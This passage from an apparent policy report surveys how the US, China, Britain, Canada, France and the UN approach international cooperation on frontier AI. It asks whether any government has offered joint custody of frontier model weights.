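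The United States has pooled resources on a larger scale than EFAI, but within one country. A presidential order of November 2025 created the Genesis Mission, which uses AI and the Department of Energy's national laboratories to speed up research. In October 2026, companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026).

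That is about twice EFAI's initial funding, but the comparison makes the American project look better funded than it is, because $1 million in computing credits usually costs a company less than $1 million to provide. AMD supports both efforts. The Genesis Mission shows that rival AI companies will contribute to a public research programme when each can keep its own model. Miles Brundage's plan would go much further by requiring them to combine their trade secrets.

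The US government has opposed international control of AI. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. That position rules out MAGIC while it lasts. It does not strictly rule out MacAskill's project, in which the United States would hold most of the votes, but the government has shown more interest in selling AI to its allies than in sharing ownership with them. An executive order in July 2025 set up a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and services.

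### China

China's main proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025. China offered the city as a possible headquarters. The organisation would encourage countries to coordinate their rules and would help developing countries build and use AI. As China presented it, the proposal included no joint frontier laboratory and no plan for members to hold Chinese AI model weights in common.

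Chinese companies have done more for outsiders by publishing models such as Kimi K3, although this gives other countries no influence over the next version.

In May 2026, OpenAI expressed support for a US-led international body that would include China. This is notable because a leading American company was willing to see its government work with China, the country's main rival. But OpenAI cannot commit either government to the idea, and its support does not commit the company to sharing its model weights.

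### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada appear on almost every list of possible founders, including those by MacAskill, the Centre for Future Generations, and Tan and colleagues, but neither country helped to found EFAI. Their governments have invested mainly in national computing and in testing models built by others.

Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer began full operation in Bristol in 2025. In December 2024, Canada announced a plan to spend up to C$2 billion on domestic AI computing. A joint laboratory could use machines like these, but both governments are funding them for their own researchers and companies, who would object to losing computing time.

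Britain and the United States have set up AI safety institutes and joined an international network of them, which was founded in November 2024 and has run joint tests of AI models. Late that year, the British and American institutes also jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In such tests, the company gives officials temporary access to the model but keeps the weights. This cooperation could help a future consortium agree on when a model is safe to release, but it gives neither government a model to use.

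### The United Nations and the Paris Call

The UN has concentrated on advice and oversight. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting where governments discuss how to govern the technology. On 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal fits Belfield's proposed inspection agency better than it fits a laboratory.

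The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, also concerns oversight. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

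France supports both rules and a joint laboratory, since it signed the Paris Call and helped to found EFAI a few weeks later. It seems to regard the two as compatible, unlike the campaigners who call the laboratory a distraction. Neither commitment has yet required enough of France to show which it would choose if it had to.

### Has anyone offered joint custody?

None of these governments has publicly offered to place frontier weights in joint custody. Such an offer would have to cover a model at or near the frontier and give at least two governments a legal right to help decide who could run and copy it. Several arrangements resemble this in one respect but differ in another.

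- ALT-EDIC, the European project for language models, is a legal body owned by states, and it can develop models for its members. But its budget is far too small for the frontier.
- The EUROPA consortium aims at the frontier. It will publish its model, so no group of governments will control the copies.
- In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. This put the weights of a leading model inside a government laboratory, but only one government was involved.
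- The United Arab Emirates has access to advanced American models, but access of this kind does not include a right to copy the weights or to stop others from using them.

The Los Alamos case, the most instructive, shows that a company will let its weights leave its buildings if it trusts the security and the customer. A second government could therefore in principle share control of such a site. The US government would have to agree, and it has most reason to refuse when the model is useful for weapons research. Close allies might have made a secret arrangement, which would not appear in the public record.

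Governments also own little frontier AI that they could share. Private companies own the leading American models, so a government that wanted to share one would have to buy the rights, take them by law or pay for a model of its own. In 1946, by contrast, the United States government owned the atomic plants it proposed to hand over.

EFAI could change this, because its members would have a claim to whatever it built. It would become the first case of joint custody only if it trained a frontier model and then decided not to publish the weights.
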